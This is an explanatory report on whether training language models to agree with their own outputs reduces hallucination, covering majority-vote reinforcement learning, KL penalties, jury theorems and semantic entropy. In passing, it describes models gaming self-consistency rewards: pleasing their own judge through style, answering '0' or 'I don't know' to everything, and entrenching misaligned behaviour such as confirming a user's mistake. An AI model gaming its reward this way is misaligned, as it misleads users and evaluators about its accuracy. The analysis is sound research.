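# Can training a language model to agree with itself reduce hallucination without ground-truth labels?

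## What it means to train a model to agree with itself

A large language model is a program that writes text by computing a probability for every possible next word, then randomly picking one according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust it using example answers or scores for its own answers until it responds usefully to questions and instructions. Even after both stages, models still produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations.

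Most training against hallucination relies on ground-truth labels, which are correct answers from outside the model, such as from a person, a reference text or a checking program. Labels cost money, and for many questions nobody has them. Consistency training tries to avoid the need for labels by adjusting a model so that its answers agree with one another. The hope is that a model will give the same answer every time when it has learned a fact, and different answers when it is guessing. The training is label-free when its whole signal comes from the model's own outputs, probabilities or internal states.

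### Hallucination

A model's guesses sometimes vary between attempts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the openly available model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials the model answered 2 or 3 every time, although the word contains one. A check for agreement would easily flag the birthday answers, but it would have much less evidence of error in the letter counts because the model kept repeating the same wrong numbers.

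Here, a hallucination is a fluent but factually false statement, made where the model could have answered correctly or said that it did not know. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) separates factuality hallucination, which departs from known facts, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the user's input or breaks the response's own logic. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) also counts text that contradicts itself. Under that definition, agreement training reduces hallucination almost by definition, because a model that keeps repeating one falsehood no longer contradicts itself. Whether agreement training reduces hallucination is a question for experiments only when hallucination means factual error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) summarises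 a related dispute over whether hallucination should be judged against an outside standard or only against the evidence given to the model.

### Accuracy, self-consistency, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Self-consistency is agreement among a model's outputs. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), which tests models on questions about over-the-counter medicines, defines it for repeated answers as the stability of the decision, whether or not the decision is right. Confidence is how sure the model is. Researchers measure it from either a statement in the model's output ("I am 80% sure") or the probability the model assigns to its answer.

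Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain it with the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain.

A single question shows how much these properties can differ. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), includes the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is Michio Sugeno. If a model answers this question ten times, its answers form 45 pairs, and the number of matching pairs is a simple measure of self-consistency.

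| Ten imagined answers | Correct answers | Matching pairs, out of 45 | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugeno six times; four different wrong names | 6 | 15 | 60% |
| One wrong name six times; four other wrong names | 0 | 15 | 60% |
| Sugeno six times; a single wrong name four times | 6 | 21 | 60% |
| Sugeno six times; four different wrong names | 6 | 15 | 95% |

Every other row differs from the top row in only one column. The all-wrong row is the troublesome one because no information available to the model distinguishes it from the top row.

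Calibration can only be measured across multiple questions. A model that correctly answers 90 of 100 easy questions and 10 of 100 hard ones is well calibrated if it states 90% confidence on each easy question and 10% on each hard one. If it swapped those confidence levels, its answers and average confidence would stay the same, but it would be badly calibrated.

In real models, too, sounding sure is only loosely related to being right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

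Wei and colleagues also measured confidence by asking each question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer came up. Confidence measured this way is self-consistency, so a model trained to agree with itself will look more confident whether or not its accuracy improves.

### What can agree with what

In the simplest relation, a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Liang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how many full stops there are in the string ".!..!..!" and received 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. They score the agreement among answers by negative entropy, which reaches its maximum of zero when all the answers are the same. These five answers score about −0.97. The string contains five full stops, so all five answers are wrong, but a model that answered 3 every time would still get the maximum score.

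A model can also be consistent across rewordings. It should give answers with the same meaning to questions with the same meaning, and its answer to a factual question should not change when the user adds an opinion.

A model that agrees with itself should also be logically consistent. If it affirms a statement, it should affirm what follows from it and deny what contradicts it. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning that argues for consistency as a general training target, gives an example. A model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should label as false the claim that the Meiji era fell in the country's feudal period. Other emperors followed Meiji, so the first claim is false, but the model's two judgments are still consistent.

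Finally, a model's answer can agree or disagree with the model's own judgment of whether it is correct. The model answers a question, then a second prompt asks the same model whether that answer is correct. If the model says it is incorrect, the two outputs conflict.

Pres and colleagues bring all of these under one formula. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be related inputs, let $p_\theta$ be the model with its adjustable numbers $\theta$ (the parameters), and let $y_i$ be an output drawn from the model for input $x_i$. A consistency function $\phi$ scores the whole group, for example 0 if the outputs stand in the required relation and −1 if they do not. The consistency objective is the expected score:

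$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1),\dots,y_n\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n)}\,\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big]$$

For repeated samples, all the inputs are the same question. In the table, the top row has 15 matching pairs and 30 mismatches, so its average score is −30/45, or about −0.67. The all-wrong row gets the same score because $\phi$ doesn't include truth unless someone adds it.

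Training can maximise this quantity alone, or add it with a weight $\lambda$ to an ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\max_\theta\;\Big(\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi\big]\Big)$$

Pres and colleagues recommend the combination because a model can satisfy many consistency functions trivially, for instance by becoming too cautious to contradict itself. The training remains label-free if $\mathcal{L}$ only rewards closeness to the starting model, but not if it rewards reproducing human-written answers. It also depends on what computes $\phi$. A program that compares two numbers adds no facts, and neither does the model acting as its own judge, but a stronger model acting as judge may add outside knowledge.

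### From agreement to a gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change a loss (a number that measures how badly the model is doing), shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. This requires a score that changes smoothly with the parameters, but a judgment of whether two texts agree jumps from no to yes. The expected score, averaged over every text the model might write, does change smoothly because it depends on the model's probabilities, but there are too many possible texts to add it up. Researchers have four main ways around this problem.

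One way to train a model to agree with itself is to compare the probabilities it gives to answers instead of the texts it generates. If the only possible answers are "true" and "false", a program can read the probability $p(s)$ that the model gives to a statement being true and the probability $p(\neg s)$ that it gives to the negation being true. Coherence requires the two to sum to one, so $(p(s)+p(\neg s)-1)^2$ can serve as a loss, and it is differentiable everywhere. A loss can also measure the distance between the answer probabilities for two wordings of a question. This method is direct and takes little compute for short answers from a fixed list, but it is much harder to apply to a paragraph, which can express one meaning in countless ways.

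Reinforcement learning can train a model on free-text outputs. The model produces several outputs, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This works because the slope of the expected reward equals the average, over outputs $y$ sampled from the model, of the reward $r(y)$ times the slope of $\log p_\theta(y)$. Only the model's probability has to be differentiable, so the reward can come from any procedure, including a yes-or-no comparison.

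Training a model to agree with itself means rewarding agreement among its sampled answers, whereas most reinforcement learning for language models bases the reward on human preferences or a program that checks answers. Under a majority-vote reward, each answer that matches the most frequent one gets 1 and the others get 0. In the top row of the table, the average reward is 0.6. Algorithms commonly subtract that average, so each "Sugeno" gets +0.4 and any other name gets −0.6. In the all-wrong row, the repeated wrong name also gets +0.4.

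Unchecked, this process can carry a model far from where it began, into odd or empty text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

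The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows faster the further apart they move. Raising an answer's probability from 60% to 70%, with the alternatives shrinking in proportion, gives a divergence of about 0.02. Raising it from 60% to 95% gives about 0.33, roughly fifteen times as much for a change three and a half times as large. A weight sets how strongly the penalty counts against the reward. The penalty needs no labels, but it also contains no information about truth, so it keeps a model near its starting point even where that starting point is wrong.

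Preference pairs avoid a separate reward during training. The model answers a question several times, and a program marks a frequent answer as preferred and a rare one as rejected. A widely used loss, direct preference optimisation, then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures both probabilities against the reference model, which partly replaces a KL penalty. The quality of the ranking depends on how reliably frequent answers are correct. When Liang and colleagues asked the small model Llama 3 8B their full-stop question, it answered 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. A pair built from those samples would prefer 3 and reject 5, the only correct answer in the set.

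The simplest method is fine-tuning on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own answers treated as if they were correct. A program samples answers, discards the ones that fail the consistency test, and trains the model on the rest with the same next-word loss used for human-written text. Pres and colleagues say a single round of this was the most common approach in earlier work. Developers can also repeat the cycle, using each new model to generate the pseudo-labels for the next.

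### An early proposal, and what would count as success

The idea of using a model's own judgments to make it more truthful came before most of these methods were routine. *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* (ryan_greenblatt, 2021), a short post published in October 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI safety, suggested asking a pretrained model such as GPT-3 a series of questions, asking a "judge" copy of the same model whether the answers were truthful, and training the first copy, probably by reinforcement learning, to be judged truthful more often. The scheme needs a list of questions but no human answers.

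He presumed that enforcing such weak self-consistency would improve truthfulness little, and thought the model would likely adapt the style of its answers to seem more truthful to itself. He also wondered whether any gain would extend beyond the questions used in training. One commenter replied that reinforcement learning was unnecessary and that fine-tuning on the accepted answers would be enough, which is the pseudo-label method. Another had heard of similar experiments that helped, but could not cite any. The post reports no results, but it is useful for its doubts, which can be turned fairly directly into things to measure.

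A model may learn only to produce answers that its own judge approves, so neither agreement nor the judge's approval can be the measure of success. The answers have to be compared with the facts, which requires labels for evaluation even when training uses none. The gains may also be limited to the training questions, so the evaluation has to use questions that were not in the training set.

Counting errors alone is also not enough, since a model that always says "I don't know" makes none. Wei and colleagues therefore grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An experiment without any training shows why all three grades matter. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain (decline to answer) whenever the model judged its two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, calculated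 by subtraction from the published scores, and correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. For Grok 4, wrong answers fell from about 47% to 15% and correct answers from 49% to 36%.

Whether that exchange is good depends on how errors are scored. Both models got worse if a wrong answer scores zero, but if it cancels out a right one, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 0.43 to 0.52 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.21. A consistency-trained model should be judged the same way. It succeeds if, on questions it has not seen, it makes fewer false claims than the model it started from, without an equally large drop in true claims.

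## What a consistency objective rewards in theory

### The invariance argument

A consistency objective is calculated only from the model's own outputs, not the correct answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question in 60% of its samples, and training on agreement raises that share to 100%. Accuracy rises from 60% to 100% if the correct answer is "yes", but falls from 40% to zero if it is "no". The objective and its gradient are the same in both cases, so training changes the model in the same way.

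The argument also applies to a question with $K$ possible answers. If we treat each answer in turn as the true one, the model's accuracy in each case is the probability it gives that answer. These probabilities add up to one both before and after training, so accuracy averaged over the $K$ cases is $1/K$ whatever the training does. Agreement can therefore improve accuracy only if the model's answers already have some connection with the truth.

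Pretrained models do have such a connection. Most people who write about Australia's capital know that it is Canberra, and models learn from what they write. If the capital were Sydney, the text would be different and so would the model. The invariance argument holds the model fixed while varying the truth, so it doesn't prove that agreement training must fail. It still shows that any gain depends on what the model has already learned, and that the objective cannot detect the questions on which the model learned something false. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which trains models on problems they make up, states that its method can only amplify existing knowledge and that consistent errors still enter the training.

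*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related limit using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It shows that a majority-vote reward carries no more information about whether a sampled answer is correct than the answer itself does. The reward can carry less, because the vote reduces dozens of samples to one answer.

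Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They start from reports that some label-free methods match training on correct answers, and describe these methods as a search for the set of behaviours that is easiest to compress, where each behaviour helps to predict the others. They prove that in semi-supervised learning, where some examples have labels and others don't, this search optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy if a pretrained model supplies the prior (the initial estimate of which behaviours are likely). The theorem is compatible with the invariance argument because the connection with the truth comes from the pretrained prior. A lower bound is only a guaranteed minimum, so raising it need not raise the accuracy itself.

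### How agreement can point to the truth

The classic reason to trust agreement is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains, the original theorem assumes that voters choose between exactly two options, that they are all equally competent and more likely to be right than wrong, and that they vote independently. If each of $M$ voters is right with probability $p$, and $M$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

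$$P_{\text{maj}}=\sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M}\binom{M}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{M-k}$$

The sum is the probability that more than half of the voters are right. If $p$ is 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% of the time with 101. If $p$ is 0.4, those figures become 25% and 2%, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

A larger majority is also more likely to be right, provided that each voter is right more often than wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 voters who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 84% after an 8–6 split. By the same calculation, a unanimous vote would be wrong less than once in 100,000 times.

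When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half of the votes, because the wrong votes can be split among the other answers. For example, a model guessing a birthday has 364 possible wrong answers. If it gives the right date in 10% of its samples and spreads the rest evenly, each wrong date comes up in only about 0.25% of samples, so the right date easily wins a vote among 100 samples.

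However, errors are not always spread across different answers. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees for self-consistency voting assume independent errors, but language models often err on the same cases. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an extreme example across different models, which on average picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on questions they got wrong. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

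Combining several answers from one model has a similar problem. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used the same model in three ways to classify speakers at city council meetings, with accuracies between 84.7% and 86.7%. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Its actual accuracy was 87.7%, one percentage point above the best of the three.

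For a given question, repeated samples from one model are drawn independently, but they all depend on the model's knowledge of that question. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a version of the jury theorem for voters who share a common influence. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that this influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. For one model answering two-option questions, this limit is the share of questions on which it answers wrongly more than half the time, and taking more samples doesn't lower that share.

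*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point by separating two sources of error in a majority vote. Either the model's most probable answer is wrong, or that answer is right but loses the vote in a finite sample. For a two-option question on which the model is right with probability $\rho$, the chance that the most probable answer loses a vote of $m$ samples is at most $\exp(-2m(\rho-\tfrac12)^2)$. With 64 samples, this bound is 0.6% whether $\rho$ is 0.7 or 0.3. The vote is therefore wrong at most 0.6% of the time when $\rho$ is 0.7, and right at most 0.6% of the time when $\rho$ is 0.3.

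### How majority-vote training sharpens a model

Voting leaves the model unchanged. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when the winner of the vote becomes a training target. They begin with the standard reinforcement-learning objective, which is the expected reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

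To solve it, let $q(y)=p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals $\beta\,(\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q))$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when $p=q$, so the objective is largest there. The optimal probability of each answer is therefore its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divided by $Z$.

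Let $p$ now stand for the current probability of the most frequent answer, the only one to earn the majority-vote reward of 1. The update multiplies it by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the remaining $1-p$ alone until the rescaling, which gives

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Each update multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not the answer is correct. When $\beta$ is 1, this factor is about 2.72.

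For example, a model might be asked to name the capitals of Australia and Brazil. For Australia, it gives Canberra (correct) a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4. For Brazil, it gives Rio de Janeiro 0.5, Brasília (correct) 0.3 and São Paulo 0.2. With $\beta=1$ and enough samples for each vote to pick the model's most probable answer, repeated updates have the following effect. The last three columns are averages over the two questions.

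| Updates | Canberra (true) | Rio de Janeiro (false) | Brasília (true) | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of majority answer | Probability of majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.50 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.482 | 0.50 | 0.767 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.494 | 0.50 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.968 | 0.953 | 0.028 | 0.498 | 0.50 | 0.960 |
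| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 1 |

The accuracy of a single sample rises by five percentage points because the gain on Australia (0.4) is larger than the loss on Brazil (0.3). The accuracy of the majority answer stays at 50%, so in this example training only makes a single sample as accurate as a majority vote from the original model already was.

Even that gain depends on the model's initial probabilities. If the model had started with a probability of 0.9 for Canberra, the average accuracy of one sample would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.50.

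Training also removes low agreement as a warning of possible error. Before the first update, a model that abstained whenever fewer than 55% of its samples agreed would have answered the Australia question correctly and declined the Brazil question. In the limit, all samples agree on both questions, so no threshold can separate them.

He and colleagues prove a general theorem about this process under two assumptions. The most frequent answer must stay the same in every round, which holds if there are enough samples, and each update must strictly increase that answer's probability. The probability then approaches 1 geometrically, at a rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, once the gap to 1 is small, each round shrinks it to about 37% of its previous size. In the limit, the model produces only responses that end in the initially most frequent answer, in the same relative proportions as before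 training.

A probability can increase every round without reaching this limit. For example, if it rises from 0.60 to 0.65 and then to 0.675, with each step half the size of the previous one, it will keep increasing but never pass 0.70. The exact update avoids this problem because it multiplies the odds by the same factor every round. Actual training takes only one gradient step per round, and He and colleagues note that this moves the model only part of the way to the exact solution. In their analysis, other rewards based on the model's own outputs, such as high probability or low entropy, also lead to sharpening.

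### Penalising distance from the starting model

That derivation uses the current model as the reference in each round, so the KL penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total. *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026), a paper about models that answer questions on images, analyses a penalty that always uses the starting model as the reference. Each exact update then multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a second round gives the same result as the first. In the capitals example, the probabilities would stop changing after one update, with Canberra at 0.803 and Rio at 0.731.

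The weight $\beta$ determines where training stops. If it were 0.1 instead of 1, the single update would already raise Rio's probability above 0.9999. Stopping early doesn't correct errors either, because Kaya and colleagues prove that the initial majority answer remains the majority after any number of rounds, which He and colleagues assume. If that answer is wrong, the true answer always ends up less probable than it started, as when Brasília falls from 0.30 to 0.16.

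That proof uses the model's exact probabilities, but with a finite number of samples the favourite can lose a vote by chance. Kaya and colleagues show that a favourite starting at 0.75 or higher has at least a 98% chance of surviving ten rounds with 32 samples per round. Narrower majorities are less secure. For the Brazil question, their general bound guarantees nothing at 32 samples per round, but at 500 it limits the chance of any change over ten rounds to about 0.1%. A chance reversal could help on that question by favouring Brasília, but could only reduce accuracy on the Australia question.

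The early stop also requires rewards of a fixed size. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of samples. Kaya and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying the penalty weight $\beta$ by the standard deviation. As the samples come to agree, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty weakens. In the Brazil question, with $\beta=1$, their formula raises the probability of Rio from 0.50 to 0.88, 0.96 and then 0.99 over three rounds, even though the reference stays fixed.

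### What shared parameters change

These derivations treat each question's probabilities as separate. In a neural network, all questions share the same parameters, so training on a question about Australia also changes the answers about Brazil. For example, if the update made the model more likely to recall a few facts before answering, Brasília might become a more likely answer than Rio even though it had never won a majority vote. Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that training on a whole set of questions can therefore do better than a majority vote of the original model.

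There is some evidence of this on reasoning problems. He and colleagues found that training a model on mostly wrong answers to some maths problems corrected its answers to others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) likewise argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the gain depends less on the accuracy of the majority labels than on whether they come from the current model.

The invariance argument still holds when questions share parameters, because it applies to all the questions together. The update from the question about Australia is the same whichever city is the capital of Brazil. If it also moves the model towards answering "Brasília", that is because the model had already learned something that makes the new habit lead to true answers. The same mechanism can spread an error from one question to another, and the objective does not distinguish between the two cases.

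### Why certainty is the easiest way to agree

The chance that two samples match is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. For the Brazil question, it starts at $0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38$. It would reach 1 if the model always answered Brasília, but moving probability from Rio to Brasília lowers it at first, to 0.36 when each has a probability of 0.4. Gradient descent follows the direction of immediate improvement, so in this case it moves the model toward Rio.

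A KL penalty adds to the advantage of the answer that was already most likely, because the penalty for becoming fully consistent is smallest for that answer. Moving all the probability to a single answer $a$ gives a divergence of $-\log p_{\text{ref}}(a)$ from the starting model, which is 0.69 for Rio, 1.20 for Brasília and 1.61 for São Paulo.

A model can also become more certain about everything at once. Suppose training multiplies all of its log-probabilities by three and then rescales. The probability of Canberra rises from 0.60 to 0.77 and that of Rio from 0.50 to 0.78, and the chance that two samples match rises to about 0.65 for Australia and 0.64 for Brazil. This change requires no knowledge of either country and is much simpler than learning which answers are right.

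Once a model has become confident, it has few chances to reverse the change. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop in which the same model generates both the answers and the training signal, so every update narrows the set of answers available for the next one. In the capitals example, Brasília appears in 30% of samples at first, but in less than 3% after three updates.

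A model can also agree with itself fully by giving answers that have little to do with the questions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn the majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every maths problem. Always answering "I don't know", the extreme form of the caution that Pres and colleagues warn about, works just as well because the answers all match.

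False beliefs are harder to detect when they are consistent with each other. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. None of these contains a contradiction, but only one is entirely true. Logical links between the questions rule out some combinations. For example, a model that says Rio is Brazil's capital should also say that the capital is on the coast, because Rio is. Those two claims are consistent, but both are false. More links would rule out more false combinations, but logic alone cannot rule out all of them, because Brazil could have kept its capital in Rio.

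The rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one is even weaker. A model can satisfy it by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, or by swapping true and false throughout. The same problem affects contrast-consistent search, a method of looking for truth in a model's internal states.

A KL penalty protects much less against plausible false answers than against strange ones. If the starting model answers "0" to a problem only once in a thousand samples, training it to always give that answer produces a divergence of 6.9, ten times the figure for Rio.

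### When choosing the highest-scoring answer helps

Some label-free methods generate several answers, score them and train the model on the highest-scoring one. The score may be the probability the model assigns to the answer, or a grade the model gives it when acting as judge. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a condition under which training on the highest-scoring answer helps. The paper states the condition for misaligned behaviour, such as confirming a user's mistake, but the mathematics works for any yes-or-no property of an answer, including whether it is false.

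Suppose we draw $k$ independent answers to one question and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is false. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, the chosen answer is no more likely to be false than a random one, and increasing $k$ never makes it more likely to be false. If $\eta$ never falls with the score, neither choosing by score nor increasing $k$ can make a false answer less likely. If $\eta$ is constant, neither has any effect on that probability.

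The highest of $k$ scores tends to be higher than a single random score, and the difference grows with $k$. The chance that the chosen answer is false is the average of $\eta$ over these higher scores, so it rises with $k$ if $\eta$ increases with the score and falls if $\eta$ decreases.

In the capitals example, let the score be the model's probability for each answer. On the Australia question, the higher score belongs to the true answer, and choosing the better of two samples cuts errors from 40% to 16%. On the Brazil question, the highest score belongs to Rio, and errors rise from 70% to 79% with two samples and 88% with three. (São Paulo is also false and has the lowest score, so $\eta$ doesn't move in one direction here, but the false favourite dominates.)

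The average error rate over both questions falls from 55% with one sample to about 47% with three, then rises back towards 50% as $k$ increases. Africa and Mani's condition applies to each question separately, so a score that correlates with accuracy on average can still be higher for the false answer to a particular question.

Africa and Mani also use the condition as a diagnostic. If $\eta$ is flat but training still changes a model's behaviour, the choice of answers cannot be the cause. They report that most of the effects in their experiments occurred when $\eta$ was flat, and that retraining alone, on the model's own outputs, may explain them.

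### Supervised training as agreement with trusted data

Ordinary training with labels also removes inconsistency, but between the model and the data. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, makes this precise with a type of diagram that can hold conflicting beliefs. The nodes are variables, such as a question $X$ and its answer $Y$. Each arrow $L$ carries a belief $p_L$ about how one variable depends on another, along with a weight $w_L$ for how much confidence the belief deserves. The inconsistency of the diagram $M$ is

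$$\mathrm{Inc}(M)=\inf_{\mu}\sum_{L:\,X\to Y}w_L\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(Y\mid x)\,\|\,p_L(Y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is a joint probability distribution over all the variables. The formula adds up how far $\mu$ departs from each belief and takes the smallest total over all choices of $\mu$. This total is zero when one distribution fits all the beliefs, and larger when even the best compromise fits them badly.

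Suppose the diagram contains a model's belief about the answer to a question and a label $y$ that is certain to be correct. The inconsistency is then $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, the usual loss for a labelled example. For the Brazil question with the label "Brasília", it is $-\log 0.3$, or about 1.20. Because the label is fixed, only a higher probability for Brasília can reduce the inconsistency. Richardson shows that the average loss over a whole dataset is also an inconsistency, apart from a constant, if confidence in the data is unlimited.

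Without the label, only the model's belief about the answer remains, so the inconsistency is zero even though the model still prefers Rio. Richardson also proves that adding beliefs to a diagram can never lower its inconsistency, which means that removing data can never raise it, however wrong the model is.

Consistency training fills the gap with more beliefs from the same model. Suppose a reworded question about Brazil's capital swaps the probabilities, giving Brasília 0.5 and Rio 0.3. With equal weights, the inconsistency between the two wordings is about 0.05. Training can eliminate it by changing either set of probabilities to match the other or by moving both to values in between, and nothing in the diagram favours Brasília.

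Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, add that even a labelled example constrains a model only if the label stays fixed. When the model and the label disagree, an algorithm can change the model's parameters, which is training, or change the label to fit the model, which is inference. It can also alter the input until the model gives the desired output, which produces an adversarial example. Training on pseudo-labels combines inference and training by first setting the label to the model's answer, then adjusting the model to fit it.

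Calculating the inconsistency of a large diagram is generally intractable, so Samiei and colleagues' algorithm works on small parts at a time. They warn that repairing an inconsistency in one part can easily create others elsewhere. Training a language model has the same problem, since each batch contains only a few of the statements the model could make. Suppose that in one batch the model answers that Rio is Brazil's capital and that the capital is not on the coast. Training might repair this by changing the second answer. The two answers would then agree and the loss on that batch would fall, but they might both contradict the model's answer elsewhere that Brazil moved its capital inland in 1960.

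## Does agreement track truth before any training?

Training on agreement can only exploit a link between agreement and truth that already exists in the model. Researchers have looked for this link in models without such training because, if it exists, disagreement among a model's answers could warn of errors without labels. They usually sample several answers to each question, measure how well the answers agree, and then use labels to check whether the model is right more often on questions where its answers agree more.

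### Voting and SelfCheckGPT

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency voting in 2022. A model works through a problem several times, and a program returns the most frequent final answer. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), the method assumes that a complex problem has several routes to its one correct answer, while errors lead to different answers. The same scattering of wrong votes helps a majority in the jury theorem.

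SelfCheckGPT, published in 2023, extended the idea from final answers to the sentences of a longer text. SelfCheckGPT samples several outputs and measures how far they disagree with each sentence, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A person's date of birth should recur in the other samples if the model has learned it, and vary if the model made it up. The method needs only the model's text, so it also works on models whose developers hide the probabilities.

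Both methods need a way to decide whether two outputs agree, which is harder for sentences than for numbers.

### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. They look for confabulations, their term for false answers that are arbitrary, in that another random draw could have produced a different answer. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

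Their program first samples ten answers to a question. It then asks a language model whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question, and puts them in the same group if both do. Finally, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ and calculates the entropy over groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x)$$

A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples as its probability. If seven answers name G12C and three name G12D, the semantic entropy is $-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.3\ln 0.3)$, or about 0.61. If all ten name G12C but each is worded differently, the semantic entropy is zero, whereas the entropy over exact wordings is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. When semantic entropy is high, the model is probably guessing.

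Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), real Google searches (NQ-Open), life sciences (BioASQ) and elementary maths (SVAMP). They withheld the reference passages that come with some of these sets, so the models had to answer from memory.

The main score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Entropy over wordings scored 0.691, a classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.687, and asking the model whether its own answer is true scored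 0.698.

A score of 0.79 means about one pair in five is in the wrong order. Some of those mistakes come from grouping answers by meaning. When one model said that a television service launched "in 1998" and also "on 1 October 1998", the program counted two meanings and raised a false alarm. Other mistakes come from errors the model learned from its training data and repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not suited to detect these errors.

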